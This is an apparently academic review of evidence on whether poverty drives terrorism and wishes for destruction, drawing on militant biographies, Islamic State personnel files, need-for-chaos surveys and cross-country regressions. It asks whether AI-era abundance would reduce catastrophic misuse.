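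However, the question about armed attacks did not distinguish soldiers from civilians, and large majorities of every group said yes, including three quarters of the unemployed and nine tenths of students. The answers therefore cannot identify the very few who would act on that view. Krueger and Malečková stressed that the answers were specific to that conflict. In *Does Poverty Cause Terrorism?*, their New Republic article for general readers, they called their results as a whole "tentative and exploratory".

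They also used polls to check whether the uprising followed an economic disappointment, and it didn't seem to. Between the summer of 1998 and February 2000, unemployment fell from 26% to 19%, and the share of Palestinians who were optimistic about the next three years rose from 51% to 56%. The uprising began that September. The first intifada, which began in December 1987, had a very different economic background. The number of Palestinian men in the labour force with at least 12 years of schooling doubled between 1982 and 1988, and the real daily wage of college graduates fell by about 30% from 1985 to 1988. The economist Joshua Angrist, who documented the fall in wages, suggested that it had contributed to the unrest. The 1987 uprising fits both Gurr's theory of frustrated expectations and Azam's model of graduate wages, but the 2000 uprising doesn't fit either very well unless expectations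 collapsed in the few months after the last poll.

### Educated militants and deadlier attacks

The economist Claude Berrebi compiled a larger set of 285 Palestinian biographies from militant groups' own publications between 1987 and 2002. JNS's *Does poverty motivate terror* (2016) reports that 16% of the militants were poor, compared with 31% of Palestinians. It also reports that 65% of the 208 militants whose education Berrebi could establish had some higher education, compared with 15% of Palestinians of the same age, sex and religion.

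Gaps in the records are unlikely to explain a difference that large. Even if none of the other 77 militants had gone beyond secondary school, the share with higher education would still be 47%, three times the figure for comparable Palestinians. Suicide bombers followed the same pattern, although Berrebi had poverty data for only 48 of them and education data for only 44. Berrebi gave JNS the same explanation Krueger and Malečková had given, that terrorism is closer to politics than to crime.

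In *Evidence about the Link Between Education, Poverty and Terrorism among Palestinians*, Berrebi reported that married people were significantly less likely to take part. This is consistent with the opportunity-cost model, since people with a spouse and children have more to lose, but some married men may have volunteered and been turned away by the armed groups. Nasra Hassan, a United Nations relief worker who interviewed nearly 250 militants and their associates between 1996 and 1999, learned that the groups generally refused to send married men with family responsibilities, or a family's only earner, on suicide missions.

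Hassan's interviews also suggest that the groups had plenty of volunteers to choose from. A Hamas leader complained to her of "hordes of young men" asking to be sent. None of the bombers she learned about was uneducated or desperately poor, and two were sons of millionaires. Bueno de Mesquita's screening model describes this situation.

Groups that screen for education seem to benefit from it. *Attack Assignments in Terror Organizations and The Productivity of Suicide Bombers* (Benmelech and Berrebi, 2007) found that organisations gave older and better educated bombers the more important targets, and that these bombers failed less often and tended to cause more casualties. Part of the extra harm presumably comes from the choice of target, since a bomber sent to a crowded place will kill more people than an equally able one sent to a quiet checkpoint. Even so, the commanders evidently believed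 that education was useful for the most important attacks. A richer society will usually educate more people, including some it fails to dissuade from violence.

Krueger drew the evidence together in *What Makes a Terrorist* (2007), based on three lectures at the London School of Economics. He added surveys from Jordan, Morocco, Pakistan and Turkey in which better educated people were generally more likely to call suicide attacks on Westerners in Iraq justified. He concluded that scholars broadly agreed that most terrorist organisations are "composed of people drawn from the elites". Gartenstein-Ross (2009), in *Book Review*, called the case against poverty as a cause "devastating", but pointed out that telling a pollster one supports terrorism is far from becoming a terrorist.

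An earlier survey by Charles Russell and Bowman Miller supports Krueger's view. It covered more than 350 members of 18 urban guerrilla groups from 1966 to 1976, including the Irish Republican Army, Italy's Red Brigades and the Japanese Red Army, and found that about two thirds had some university education. But Russell and Miller worked from newspaper reports, which name leaders more often than followers. The claim about elites also does not fit some later groups well.

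### Why so many engineers?

In *Why are there so many Engineers among Islamic Radicals?* (2009), the sociologists Diego Gambetta and Steffen Hertog compiled a list of 404 members of violent Islamist groups in the Muslim world, from 30 nationalities. Of the 284 whose education they could trace, 196 (69%) had at least started a degree. By comparison, about 12% of young people in the Arab world went on to higher education at the time.

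The subject is known for 178 of these students and graduates. Seventy-eight had studied engineering and 34 had studied Islamic studies, the second most common subject. Engineers made up 44% of the militants with a known subject but only about 18% of male students in their home countries, so their odds of appearing on the list were roughly three and a half times those of other students. Missing records can't explain this overrepresentation. Even if nobody with an incomplete record had been an engineer, engineers would still make up 19% of all 404 militants, compared with an estimated 3.5% of working men.

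Their earlier working paper, *Engineers of Jihad* (2007), set out four possible explanations. A few engineers might have joined the movement by historical accident and then brought in their friends. Groups might recruit engineers for their technical skills. Engineers might have found the social conditions in their countries especially frustrating. Or engineering might attract people whose way of thinking suits a radical Islamist ideology.

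Engineers were over-represented in many groups and in nearly every nationality. This is hard to explain as an accident of friends recruiting friends, which should have produced clusters.

Technical skill could have helped some engineers get into violent groups, but it doesn't explain the overall pattern. If groups had wanted engineers for their ability to build bombs, the engineers should mostly have done technical work, but Slate reported Gambetta and Hertog's finding that they were just as likely to hold leadership roles as to handle explosives. Left-wing groups such as the Red Army Faction in Germany and the Red Brigades in Italy also used bombs, yet Gambetta and Hertog found no engineer among 17 Red Army Faction members with known higher education, and only one among 16 members of the Red Brigades and similar Italian groups. Those organisations attracted students of law, the humanities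 and the social sciences.

Engineering is among the hardest degrees to get into in much of the Muslim world, so its graduates expect good careers, but many met stagnant economies instead. The case that frustrated ambition led some of them to militancy rests partly on an exception, Saudi Arabia, where few militants were engineers. In two samples combined, only two of the 20 Saudis with a known subject had studied engineering. Frustration would explain this if oil-rich Saudi Arabia had enough good jobs for its own engineers.

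Poor job prospects can't be the full explanation, because engineers were also prominent among jihadists in Western countries, where an engineering degree usually leads to decent work. Of the 22 Western jihadists whose field of study Gambetta and Hertog could establish, 13 were engineers. Engineers were also not over-represented among 205 non-Islamist Palestinian militants, although they had lived in the same depressed economy as the Islamists.

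The remaining explanation is some match between engineers and particular ideologies. Gambetta and Hertog also found engineers on the violent far right, including six of 29 educated extremists in Germany and Austria and four of seven educated leaders in the United States. According to a summary of their evidence in The Independent, American engineers were unusually likely to be both right-wing and religious, and there was "piecemeal evidence" that engineers more often dislike ambiguity and believe society can be made to run like a clock. At a seminar recorded in the Carnegie Endowment's *Engineers of Jihad* (2009), Hertog favoured cognitive factors like these over recruitment for skills. But the far-right samples are tiny, most people with these attitudes never hurt anyone, and the chance that any given Muslim engineer becomes a violent Islamist is minute.

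Gambetta and Hertog concluded that mindset and social conditions worked together. If so, abundance might remove the social conditions, but only if it restored the careers that these graduates had expected. Whatever the cause, the people most over-represented in these groups have a technical education. This should raise estimates of catastrophic misuse, because they start closer to having the skills that a difficult attack requires.

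### Poorer recruits in Europe

The jihadists whom Gambetta and Hertog studied in Western countries were not otherwise an elite. Their second list has 265 people whom the authorities linked to 36 attacks or plots in the West through 2006. Most of the names came from the terrorism researcher Edwin Bakker's list of European jihadists. About a fifth of the 265 had a criminal background. For 38 people, Gambetta and Hertog could establish only their occupation, and none had a professional job. They judged that far more of the Western group came from the lower and lower middle classes.

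The records are worst on education. Gambetta and Hertog found information for only 54 of the 265, and 33 of those had been to university. That is 61% of the people with known education, not far below the figure for the Muslim world. Gambetta and Hertog instead counted everyone with no information as a non-graduate, which gives 12.5%, compared with 48.5% when they treated the first list in the same way. They argued that reporters who mentioned one plotter's degree would probably have mentioned another's, and that the jobs and criminal records also support this assumption. This is reasonable, but the size of the contrast between the two regions depends heavily on what one assumes about the 211 people whose education is unknown.

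Even on the lower estimate, the Western cases don't show that poverty was the cause. Many of these men belonged to immigrant minorities with below-average incomes, so a group that recruited at random from those communities would probably include many poor people. A criminal record is also ambiguous evidence, since it may reflect a shortage of legal work, a willingness to break rules that a good salary would not have changed, or contacts who could supply money and false papers.

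These cases still weaken any general claim that terrorists come from better-off backgrounds. A Palestinian organisation with more volunteers than it needed could be selective. Small circles of friends in a European city usually can't, and their members may resemble the volunteers a larger organisation would have turned away.

### The Islamic State's personnel files

The largest set of records comes from the Islamic State, whose officials wrote down the age, schooling, marital status, country of residence and preferred role of foreigners who crossed into Syria to join. Someone, probably a defector, leaked the files. *Unemployment and Violent Extremism* (Abdel Jelil, Bhatia and colleagues, 2019) analysed the entries for 3,965 foreign recruits who arrived between early 2013 and late 2014. West Point's Combating Terrorism Center estimated that the files covered about 31% of the foreigners who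 joined in that period.

The World Bank published a first analysis of Islamic State recruits in 2016. South China Morning Post's *Islamic State recruits are above average when it comes to education* quoted its statement that poverty "is not a driver of radicalization into violent extremism". Recruits from the Middle East, North Africa and South and East Asia were considerably better educated than was typical there. Etemaad Daily's *Daesh fighters more educated than others* noted that recruits from Europe and other rich countries had about as much schooling as their compatriots.

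The World Bank report also blamed a lack of "economic inclusion", according to the extracts in Human Rights Voices' *Economic and Social Inclusion to Prevent Violent Extremism* (2016). Abdel Jelil and colleagues tested that idea more carefully. They divided each country's workers into three levels of schooling and checked whether the level with relatively high unemployment also sent relatively many recruits to Syria. They made the comparison within countries to avoid confusing the effect of unemployment with other differences between countries.

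In countries near Syria, a 10% rise in a group's unemployment rate, say from 20% to 22%, was associated with about 2.5% more recruits. The effect shrank with distance and disappeared by about 2,500 kilometres, perhaps because a long journey discourages people who are only half persuaded. Recruits could therefore be better educated than their neighbours and still be driven to leave partly by unemployment.

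This is some of the best individual-level evidence that economic conditions matter, but it has two weaknesses. Abdel Jelil and colleagues knew the unemployment rate among people with the same schooling but not whether a particular recruit had a job, so the recruits who left might all have been employed. Wage data were also scarce, so they could check in only 12 countries that pay did not explain the result.

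The pattern also doesn't show why unemployment mattered. A jobless graduate gives up less income by leaving, which fits the opportunity-cost model, but may also feel cheated of a promised career. Abdel Jelil and colleagues accepted both explanations but leaned towards grievance, because by most accounts the Islamic State paid badly.

Other research gives less reason to blame unemployment. In Krueger and Malečková's polls, unemployed Palestinians were the group least in favour of armed attacks. Their review of hate crimes, which they considered closely related to terrorism, found no connection between unemployment and monthly attacks on minorities in New York from 1987 to 1995. It also found no connection between unemployment and violence against foreigners across 543 German counties in the early 1990s, once researchers had separated the former East from the West. Unemployment may matter more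 when an organisation offers people somewhere to go and a role there.

The roles that recruits asked for fit that suggestion. Those who asked to be administrators were more likely to have been to university, those who asked to be suicide fighters were more likely to have finished secondary school, and those who asked to be ordinary fighters were more likely to have had only primary schooling. Fewer than a quarter of recruits claimed even an intermediate knowledge of Islamic law, though the odds of claiming it were about three times higher for the university-educated than for those with primary schooling at most. Recruits gave all of these answers to an official of the armed group when they arrived, and some may have changed them to make themselves look better.

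### Choosing whom to compare militants with

Most of these studies compare militants with the general population. The political scientist Alexander Lee thought that, to learn what makes people violent, researchers should instead compare militants with peaceful activists who hold similar views. Political engagement of any kind tends to rise with income and education, so finding that terrorists are better educated than average may show only that they are politically active.

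*Who Becomes a Terrorist?* (Lee 2011) compares violent and nonviolent opponents of British rule in Bengal, using police files from 1906 to 1939. The violent activists had more education and better jobs than the average Bengali, but were less educated and less wealthy than the nonviolent ones. Lee's explanation is that poor people are less likely to have the information that draws someone into politics, and that among those who do get involved, the people with the most to lose tend to choose nonviolent politics.

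This is good evidence for opportunity cost because it appears among people who already care about the cause, as the model predicts. But the evidence comes from one colony a century ago, and police files depend on whom the police chose to watch. A wealthy man who secretly gave money to bombers might have a file as a peaceful campaigner, or no file at all.

Profiles of Individual Radicalization in the United States (PIRUS) is a database that researchers at the University of Maryland built from public records. It covers Islamist, far-right, far-left and single-issue extremists since 1948, including people whose offences were not violent. *Correlates of Violent Political Extremism in the United States* (2018), by LaFree, Jensen and colleagues, used it to compare violent extremists with nonviolent ones. The violent extremists were more likely to lack stable employment, to have a criminal record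 or a history of mental illness, and to have radical friends. Education and marriage made no significant difference once the other factors were controlled for. The public records were missing a lot of data, but the results held under several methods of filling in the missing values.

The employment finding supports Lee, but the finding that education had no effect does not. It is also unclear whether unemployment leads people to join violent groups, since a man may lose his job because he spends his nights planning an attack or has been in prison.

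Lee's argument only partly supports the view that prosperity reduces terrorism, though it is sometimes treated as a full defense of it. In a hypothetical district of 10,000 adults, 1,000 are well off. If 20% of the well-off and 1% of the others are politically active, the district has 200 well-off activists and 90 poorer ones. If 5% of the well-off activists and 10% of the poorer ones turn violent, ten militants come from the first group and nine from the second. The militants are on average richer than the population but poorer than the other activists, as in Bengal.

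If everyone became well off and behaved as the well-off did before, there would be 2,000 activists, of whom 100 would turn violent, more than five times as many as at the start. If wealth instead drew nobody new into politics and only made the existing 290 activists more cautious, about 14 would turn violent, roughly a quarter fewer than at the start. The outcome depends on whether money itself makes people political, or whether the old elite was active because of its rank and connections, which not everyone can have. Police files can't settle that, but people who didn't need to work would have a lot of free time for politics.

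### What a life history leaves open

The records show that people do not have to be poor to join a violent group. They also give a rough upper limit on how much ending poverty could directly reduce membership. Berrebi found that 16% of Palestinian militants were poor, so even if escaping poverty had led all of them to leave the movement, 84% of the militants would have remained. For the Hezbollah fighters, the figure is 72%. The limit is lower still if a group could replace the members it lost with people it had been turning away.

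Poverty could, however, lead people who aren't poor themselves to violence. A doctor's son may join a violent group because he is angry that his neighbors are poor, which Krueger and Malečková called a Robin Hood model of terrorism. His biography would count as evidence against poverty as a cause, even though a general rise in living standards might have kept him from joining.

The harder problem is that a biography cannot show how the same person would have acted with more money. Families with strong political convictions might push their children through school and also raise them to fight. Educated people would then be over-represented among militants even if education had no effect on violence. Unmeasured influences could also hide a real effect, which is why Krueger and Malečková warned that finding no correlation does not prove that there is no causal effect. For example, a comfortable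 upbringing might have restrained some of the Hezbollah fighters' neighbours, even though other influences led the fighters to join.

Most of the records also reduce a person's economic life to a single entry, such as a father's trade or the highest school grade attended. They rarely show whether the person's economic situation had been improving or worsening in the year before joining, which is the change that theories of expectation and humiliation focus on. A newly promoted engineer and an engineer who had just lost his job could both be recorded as "middle class".

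Records of group members also miss many of the people who plot mass killing alone, because they never pass through a recruiter's office or get an obituary in a party newspaper. For people who did join a group, the records don't show what they would have done if their income had changed for reasons unrelated to their character, family or politics.

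## Surveys of support for violence and wishes for destruction

Obituaries, police files and personnel records cover people who had already joined a group or come to the attention of the authorities. Surveys also reach people who approve of violence, or say they would use it, but have never acted. Researchers can ask them about their income, friends and resentments in the same interview, and compare them with people who reject violence. But endorsing violence in a questionnaire takes little effort, and people who do so may never come close to committing any.

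### Income compared with other risk factors

*Cognitive and behavioral radicalization* (Wolfowicz, Litmanovitz and colleagues, 2021) combined 127 studies from 20 OECD countries and distinguished three outcomes. Radical attitudes are support for violence in the name of a cause, radical intentions are a stated willingness to take part in it, and radical behaviour is actual violence, ranging from non-lethal attacks on people or property to terrorism.

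The table gives the correlation of each factor with each outcome. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and zero means no relationship. A negative correlation for income means that richer people tend to be less radical.

| Factor | Attitudes | Intentions | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | −0.04 | −0.03* | no estimate |
| Education | −0.07 | −0.03* | −0.04* |
| Unemployment | 0.05 | 0.06* | 0.19 |
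| Recent job loss | no estimate | no estimate | 0.37 |
| Feeling that one is treated worse than others | 0.11 | 0.14* | no estimate |
| Feeling that one's group is worse off than others | 0.16 | 0.36 | no estimate |
| Perceived injustice | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Thrill-seeking | 0.31 | no estimate | 0.19 |
| Low self-control | 0.25 | no estimate | 0.28 |
| Delinquent or radical friends | 0.17 | no estimate | 0.30 |

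*Not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that a factor accounts for. Income accounts for less than 0.2% of the variation in attitudes, and thrill-seeking for nearly 10%.

Even with a correlation as weak as −0.04, abundance could still reduce extreme approval of violence. Suppose, generously, that the correlation is entirely due to income's effect on approval, that doubling someone's income moves them up one standard deviation in income, and that approval follows a bell curve. A tenfold rise in everyone's income would then lower average approval by only 0.13 standard deviations. But the far end of a bell curve thins out quickly, so if one person in a thousand were above some extreme level of approval before the rise, the number above it would fall by more than a third.

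Nobody knows whether the curve has that shape at the extreme, and the direction of the correlation differs between samples. Wolfowicz and colleagues found a correlation of −0.13 in American samples but +0.14 in two samples from outside Europe and the United States. With a positive correlation, the same calculation predicts more extremists in a richer world.

Unemployment has almost no correlation with approving of violence but a larger one with committing it. That fits the opportunity-cost model, in which losing a wage can change what people do without changing what they believe. Opinion polls would then understate how much economic circumstances matter. However, the unemployment figure averages studies with very different results, and the job-loss figure comes from only two estimates. Some people may also have lost their jobs because of their extremism, as with the American extremists in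 the PIRUS database.

Previous imprisonment had the strongest correlation with violent behaviour, at 0.63. Wolfowicz and colleagues concluded that the factors behind ordinary crime matter most for radicalisation too. This may not extend to catastrophic misuse, because low self-control makes a street attack more likely but would hinder a project that takes months of patient work.

Social ties can raise or lower support for violence. People with few social contacts were somewhat more likely to approve of violence (0.16), and people closely connected to their own group were more willing to use it (0.23). *Is radicalization a family issue?*, a later review of research on families, found less radicalisation among people committed to their families and more among those with extremist relatives.

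The review's search for studies ended in March 2020. In 2024, *Update on Campbell's Countering Violent Extremism programme* repeated its main conclusions. The most substantial follow-up, *An international tournament of risk factors for radical intentions* (Bélanger, Gómez and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 10,407 people in 40 countries. The researchers recruited supporters of the main governing party in most countries, and adherents of the main religion in Muslim-majority countries and India. They asked participants how willing they were to use violence for their party or faith, for example by physically attacking people who ridiculed it.

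Bélanger and colleagues took the 12 factors with the strongest correlations in the earlier review and tested them together to see which still mattered after accounting for the others. The three that clearly did were a readiness to excuse violence, an obsessive attachment to the cause, and a feeling of being discriminated against. The belief that one's group is worse off than others had looked strong on its own but added little here. Income was not among the 12 because its correlation had been too weak.

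Bélanger and colleagues also questioned 80 jihadists in Spanish prisons. Those who excused violence or had an obsessive attachment were again more willing to use violence, while the link with discrimination was weaker and less certain. Prisoners have good reason to hide such views, and 80 is a small sample. But if the pattern is right, the people closest to real violence differ from others mainly in their commitment and moral reasoning, and it isn't obvious how higher incomes would change either.

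### Being poor and feeling poor

In countries where armed groups operate, some people refuse to answer when asked directly whether they support one, and others say whatever seems safest. For *Poverty and Support for Militant Politics*, Blair, Fair and colleagues (2013) therefore avoided the direct question when they surveyed a nationally representative sample of 6,000 Pakistanis about four militant organisations, including al-Qaeda and the Afghan Taliban.

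The researchers used an endorsement experiment, which measures attitudes toward a militant group without asking respondents to state them. All respondents rated their support for certain policies, but a randomly chosen half also heard that the group backed each policy. Because of this random assignment, any difference in average support between the halves reflects how people feel about the group. For instance, if support for a reform averaged 70 points out of 100 without the endorsement and 64 with it, the endorsement lowered support by six points.

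The Monkey Cage (2011), a political science blog, reported on an early version of the study, which found that Pakistanis on average disliked all four militant organisations. Poor Pakistanis disliked them more than middle-class Pakistanis did, and the dislike was strongest among the urban poor, especially in violent districts. Blair and colleagues attribute this to the urban poor suffering most from the militants' attacks.

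That is strong evidence, at least for Pakistan, against the idea that poverty increases sympathy for militants. But making people richer wouldn't necessarily increase sympathy. If exposure to attacks explains why poor people dislike militants, a family that earned more but stayed in the same neighbourhood might feel just as hostile. The method also yields only averages for large groups, so it can't identify the few people, poor or rich, who would fight for al-Qaeda.

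*Relative Poverty, Perceived Violence, and Support for Militant Politics* (Fair, Littman and colleagues, 2016) gives two possible explanations for such results. Living in poverty might directly change people's attitudes, or the perception of being poor might. Abundance could end poverty without ending that perception.

Across the studies that Wolfowicz and colleagues combined, feeling personally deprived correlated more strongly with radical attitudes than income did, and feeling that one's group was deprived correlated more strongly still. This supports Gurr's later emphasis on a sense of injustice.

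But the comparison probably overstates the importance of relative deprivation. People often misreport their income or decline to give it, which weakens correlations with income. Answers about unfair treatment are opinions, as are answers about violence, so one outlook can shape both. Radical movements also teach their followers to see themselves as victims, and a survey that measures grievance and radicalism at the same time can't show which came first.

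### The need for chaos

Most of this research concerns violence for a cause. Other studies measure the wish to see everything destroyed, which is closer to the motive that catastrophic misuse might require. *The “Need for Chaos” and Motivations to Share Hostile Political Rumors* (Petersen, Osmundsen and Arceneaux, 2023) defined the need for chaos as a wish to tear down the existing order so that something new can start. It measured this need in eight American surveys between 2018 and 2022, with 10,921 participants in total.

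Participants rated seven statements on a scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. Some are political, such as the claims that society should be burned to the ground and that institutions are beyond repair and people must tear them down and start again. Others have little to do with politics, such as "Sometimes I just feel like destroying beautiful things" and a statement about getting a kick out of natural disasters in foreign countries. The most extreme describes fantasising about a disaster that wipes out most of humanity so that a small group can start over.

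Most people reject these statements. In the first survey, of 1,004 adults, the average score was 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the most common score was 0. A minority expressed some to strong agreement with many of the statements. Science News' *Why some chaos-seekers just want to watch the world burn* put the share of Americans who desire chaos at about 15%. PsyPost (2022) quoted researchers who discussed a figure of 20%. These shares depend on where researchers draw the line between high and low scores, so neither measures how many people want mass death.

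*Some people just want to watch the world burn* (Arceneaux, Gravelle and colleagues, 2021) used large representative surveys from Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States to look for different types of chaos-seeker. It found some who seem to want chaos in order to rebuild society and others who enjoy destruction for its own sake. The researchers told PsyPost that a considerable fraction of the 20% imagined rebuilding institutions without violence. Petersen and colleagues, however, wrote that chaos-seekers want the respect they think they personally deserve, rather than a better society for everyone.

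### Status, loneliness and social standing

Petersen and colleagues theorize that the need for chaos arises when someone who craves status feels shut out. Such a person may see disorder as a way to rise, because it removes the people above them or creates conditions in which aggressive people do well. One survey tested this by measuring how willing participants were to take risks for status, how lonely they felt, and where they placed themselves on a ten-step ladder. The top step stood for the people in society with the most job security and respect.

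The need for chaos was higher among lonely people and people who would take risks for status, and lower among those who placed themselves near the top of the social ladder. Willingness to take risks for status was not linked to the need for chaos among people who did not feel lonely at all or who placed themselves at the top.

Another survey, of 1,006 white and 1,157 Black Americans, distinguished between losing status and failing to gain it, and between one's own status and that of one's group. Scores were most strongly linked to fear of losing one's own place in society, and less strongly to feeling kept from rising. After adjusting for income, education, age and gender, a person whose fear of losing their place was one standard deviation above average scored 0.05 higher on the scale from 0 to 1, a modest effect of about a fifth of the scale's standard deviation. Black participants reported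 more worry about status on average, but white men's scores rose more steeply with such worries than anyone else's.

These results count against the idea that abundance alone would help, because social standing is a positional good. Petersen and colleagues added that rising inequality can make even well-off people feel that others are overtaking them.

Bertrams and Krispenz (2026), in *Initial examination of the Need for Chaos (Revised) Scale in German*, found that the need for chaos was more closely related to personality than to self-rated social status. They gave a German translation of the scale to 817 people recruited online, a sample that did not represent the general population. The need for chaos had a correlation of −0.10 with people's own rating of their social status, 0.46 with a measure of callous and exploitative personality traits, and 0.48 with the view that political violence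 can be justified.

The two studies are compatible. Low status may strongly affect a few callous people but have little effect on most others, which is roughly what Petersen and colleagues' theory predicts. If so, raising everyone's standard of living would be a very indirect way to influence those few.

### Why millions of chaos-seekers produce so few attackers

The United States has about 260 million adults, so a share of 15% would mean 39 million chaos-seekers. If one in 10,000 of them attempted a mass killing each year, there would be 3,900 attempts a year, far more than actually happen. Even 39 attempts a year would be only one for every million chaos-seekers. Attackers must therefore differ from other people with the same score almost entirely in ways the scale doesn't measure.

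A fall in the share is therefore hard to interpret. Suppose prosperity cut it from 15% to 10%, leaving 13 million fewer chaos-seekers. Attempts would also fall by a third if the 39 attackers were as likely as other chaos-seekers to lose the wish for chaos. But if the 13 million were mostly people who had been complaining about politicians, attempts might not fall at all.

Surveys are also far too small to find the attackers themselves. With 39 attackers in a population of 260 million, researchers would have to interview nearly seven million people to expect to meet one. The entire need-for-chaos project had fewer than 11,000 participants.

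Careless answers add to the problem, because even a small error rate can exceed the true rate of a rare attitude. If one respondent in a hundred clicks at random or endorses the end of humanity as a joke, a projection to the whole country would overcount extremists by up to 2.6 million. Petersen and colleagues took several precautions. In one survey they kept only participants who said they never gave joking or insincere answers to questionnaires. They also dropped anyone who gave the same rating to Bernie Sanders, Ted Cruz, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, which suggests the respondent wasn't reading the questions.

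These checks probably catch bored respondents more reliably than mischievous ones, because someone who enjoys misleading researchers can also lie about doing so. Petersen and colleagues found that people with a high need for chaos were more inclined to share hostile rumours to amuse their friends, so chaos-seekers and mischievous respondents may overlap.

Some participants tend to agree with whatever they read, and agreement with any of the original seven statements raises a person's score. To check whether this affected the results, Petersen and colleagues tried a version with two extra statements in favour of order, and scores had a very similar distribution. But Bertrams and Krispenz found that the two extra statements were only weakly related to the other seven in German. The extra statements seem to measure a liking for rules, and a person can be indifferent to rules without wanting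 destruction. A habit of agreeing may therefore explain more of the high scores than the American check suggested.

Other answers are sincere but expressive, meaning that people use the question to show how angry they are. Someone who agrees that institutions should burn may be thinking of a corrupt legislature, without wanting anyone to be hurt. The German averages fit this reading. On a scale from 1 (strongest disagreement) to 7, the two statements about tearing down or burning institutions both averaged 1.83, while the one about destroying beautiful things averaged 1.41. At least half of the participants chose the strongest disagreement for every one of the seven statements.

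However, the answers aren't all empty talk. People with a high need for chaos more often said they would use violence for a political cause. They also behaved more aggressively in a game played for real money, in which each player could yield or fight for a larger share. But choosing to fight in a laboratory game is very different from killing someone.

### From attitude to action

Psychologists who study radicalisation now treat opinion and action separately. Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko describe two pyramids. The first ranks people by belief, from those who are neutral, through sympathisers, to the few who feel a personal duty to fight. The second ranks them by action, from doing nothing to terrorism. Most extremists are near the top of the first pyramid but at the bottom of the second. Wolfowicz and colleagues estimate that under 1% of people with radical views ever commit radical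 violence.

Radical attitudes do predict behaviour to some extent. In the same review, they had a correlation of 0.48 with radical intentions and 0.30 with radical behaviour, making them among the better predictors available. But many of the behaviour studies asked young people about minor political violence, and moving from that to mass killing is likely to be harder still. A person needs the means, a plan, some confidence that it will work, and a willingness to face the consequences.

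AI may make some people more likely to act on their attitudes. A system that helps people cause mass destruction removes one obstacle for chaos-seekers who do nothing because it is far beyond their ability, but it changes little for those who never meant what they said. Surveys don't distinguish between these two groups, and the number of people willing to act depends on the size of the first.

### Following the same people over time

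None of the surveys described here compared the same people's answers about violence before and after a large change in their income, which would be the most direct survey evidence on abundance. In 186 of the 206 samples that Wolfowicz and colleagues analysed, people answered questions only once. Nine samples were followed over time, but the interviews were close together and answers changed little. The job-loss estimate concerns a change in people's circumstances but doesn't show how their views developed before and after they lost the job.

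Petersen and colleagues surveyed the same people twice and found that when someone's need for chaos rose or fell, their readiness to endorse hostile rumours moved with it. They did not report whether need for chaos changed when people's incomes did. Scores taken between five and a half weeks and ten months apart correlated at about 0.7, so people kept roughly the same position relative to others but moved noticeably. Some of that movement is measurement error, but the rest suggests that need for chaos can shift within a year, so a change in living conditions might plausibly affect it.

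A long-running survey could test whether changes in income affect support for violence and wishes for destruction. It could ask a few questions about them each year and compare participants' answers before and after they are promoted, inherit money or lose their jobs. It would need many thousands of people, because large changes in income are uncommon and the expected effects are small. It would still measure the wishes of people who will almost certainly never attack anyone.

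## Comparisons between rich and poor countries

Biographies and surveys compare people within a society, but abundance would change the whole society, including its schools, police and politics. Comparisons between countries capture those wider changes. If prosperity reduces terrorism, richer countries should suffer fewer attacks than poorer ones, or produce fewer attackers, after researchers account for other differences between countries.

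Most of these studies use regression, which finds the equation that best fits the data. A simple version is

*ln(attacks) = a + b × ln(income per head) + c × (other characteristics)*

The number *b* is roughly the percentage change in attacks that accompanies a 1% rise in income. If *b* is −0.5, a country with 10% more income per head has about 5% fewer attacks. The other characteristics, known as controls, might include population, terrain and political freedom. Researchers add them to avoid mistaking the effect of mountains, say, for an effect of income.

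*Income and Terrorism* (Jetter, Mahmood and Stadelmann, 2021) sorted more than thirty earlier studies of income and terrorism by their findings. The largest group found no statistically significant link. The rest were split between studies that found less terrorism in richer countries and studies that found more.

One reason is that the studies count different things. Domestic terrorism involves only one country, while transnational terrorism involves attackers, victims or a location from at least two. For transnational attacks, researchers must also choose whether to assign each attack to the country where it happened or to the country the attackers came from. The September 11 attacks would be assigned to the United States under the first method and mainly to Saudi Arabia, the home of 15 of the 19 hijackers, under the second.

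Whether a study sorts attacks by where they happen or by where the attackers come from can change its result. *Poverty, Political Freedom, and the Roots of Terrorism* (Abadie, 2004) cites work by Alan Krueger and David Laitin, who found that among countries with similar civil liberties, poor countries did not produce more transnational terrorism than rich ones, but rich countries were more often the targets. A study that sorts attacks by place could therefore mistakenly conclude that wealth makes people more likely to become terrorists. The attackers' origin is a better indicator of how many people are willing to carry out attacks, but the Global Terrorism Database, a widely used record based on news reports, doesn't include it.

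### Income and political freedom

Most terrorism is domestic, so Abadie wanted a measure that covered both kinds. He used a risk agency's rating of 186 countries for 2003–04, which runs from 1 to 100. (The agency called it the Global Terrorism Index, but it is not the yearly index that now has that name.)

A 1% rise in income per head was associated with a 0.17% fall in the risk score when Abadie controlled only for regional differences. At that rate, a country with ten times the income of another would have a score about a third lower. But the association weakened when he controlled for political rights, and it was no longer statistically significant once he added linguistic diversity. When he added land area, elevation and tropical climate, the estimate was smaller than its margin of error.

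Terrorism can also make a country poorer, which would make poverty look more dangerous than it is. Countries with much of their land far from the sea tend to grow more slowly, and terrorism can't change their geography. Abadie therefore used only the income differences linked to distance from the sea, assuming that distance affects terrorism only through income. He again found no significant effect of income, and with all the controls included, the estimated risk was slightly higher in richer countries. The test is weak because distance from the sea predicted income only loosely and might affect terrorism in other ways, such as through smuggling routes.

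Political freedom mattered more than wealth. The risk of terrorism was low in countries with extensive political rights, highest in those with few, and somewhat lower in the most repressive. North Korea had the lowest risk score of all. Abadie suggested that harsh regimes suppress terrorism along with all other dissent, and that countries with intermediate levels of freedom are often changing political systems under weak governments. In Spain, deaths from terrorism rose sharply in the late 1970s, as democracy arrived, and then gradually declined.

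These ratings come from analysts, who may share the common assumption that unstable countries are dangerous. But counts of actual attacks are also lower in free countries. Estimates in *The Changing Nonlinear Relationship between Income and Terrorism* (Enders, Hoover and Sandler, 2014) imply that countries classed as free had about 85% fewer domestic attacks with casualties than other countries of similar income and population, both before and after 1993.

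If wealth helps make countries freer, and freedom reduces terrorism, then a regression that controls for freedom removes part of wealth's effect. Abadie's result therefore shows no clear benefit from wealth without political change, but it doesn't rule out a benefit from wealth that brings such change. Whether wealth from AI would do so is uncertain, and Amodei sees only a loose connection between development and democracy.

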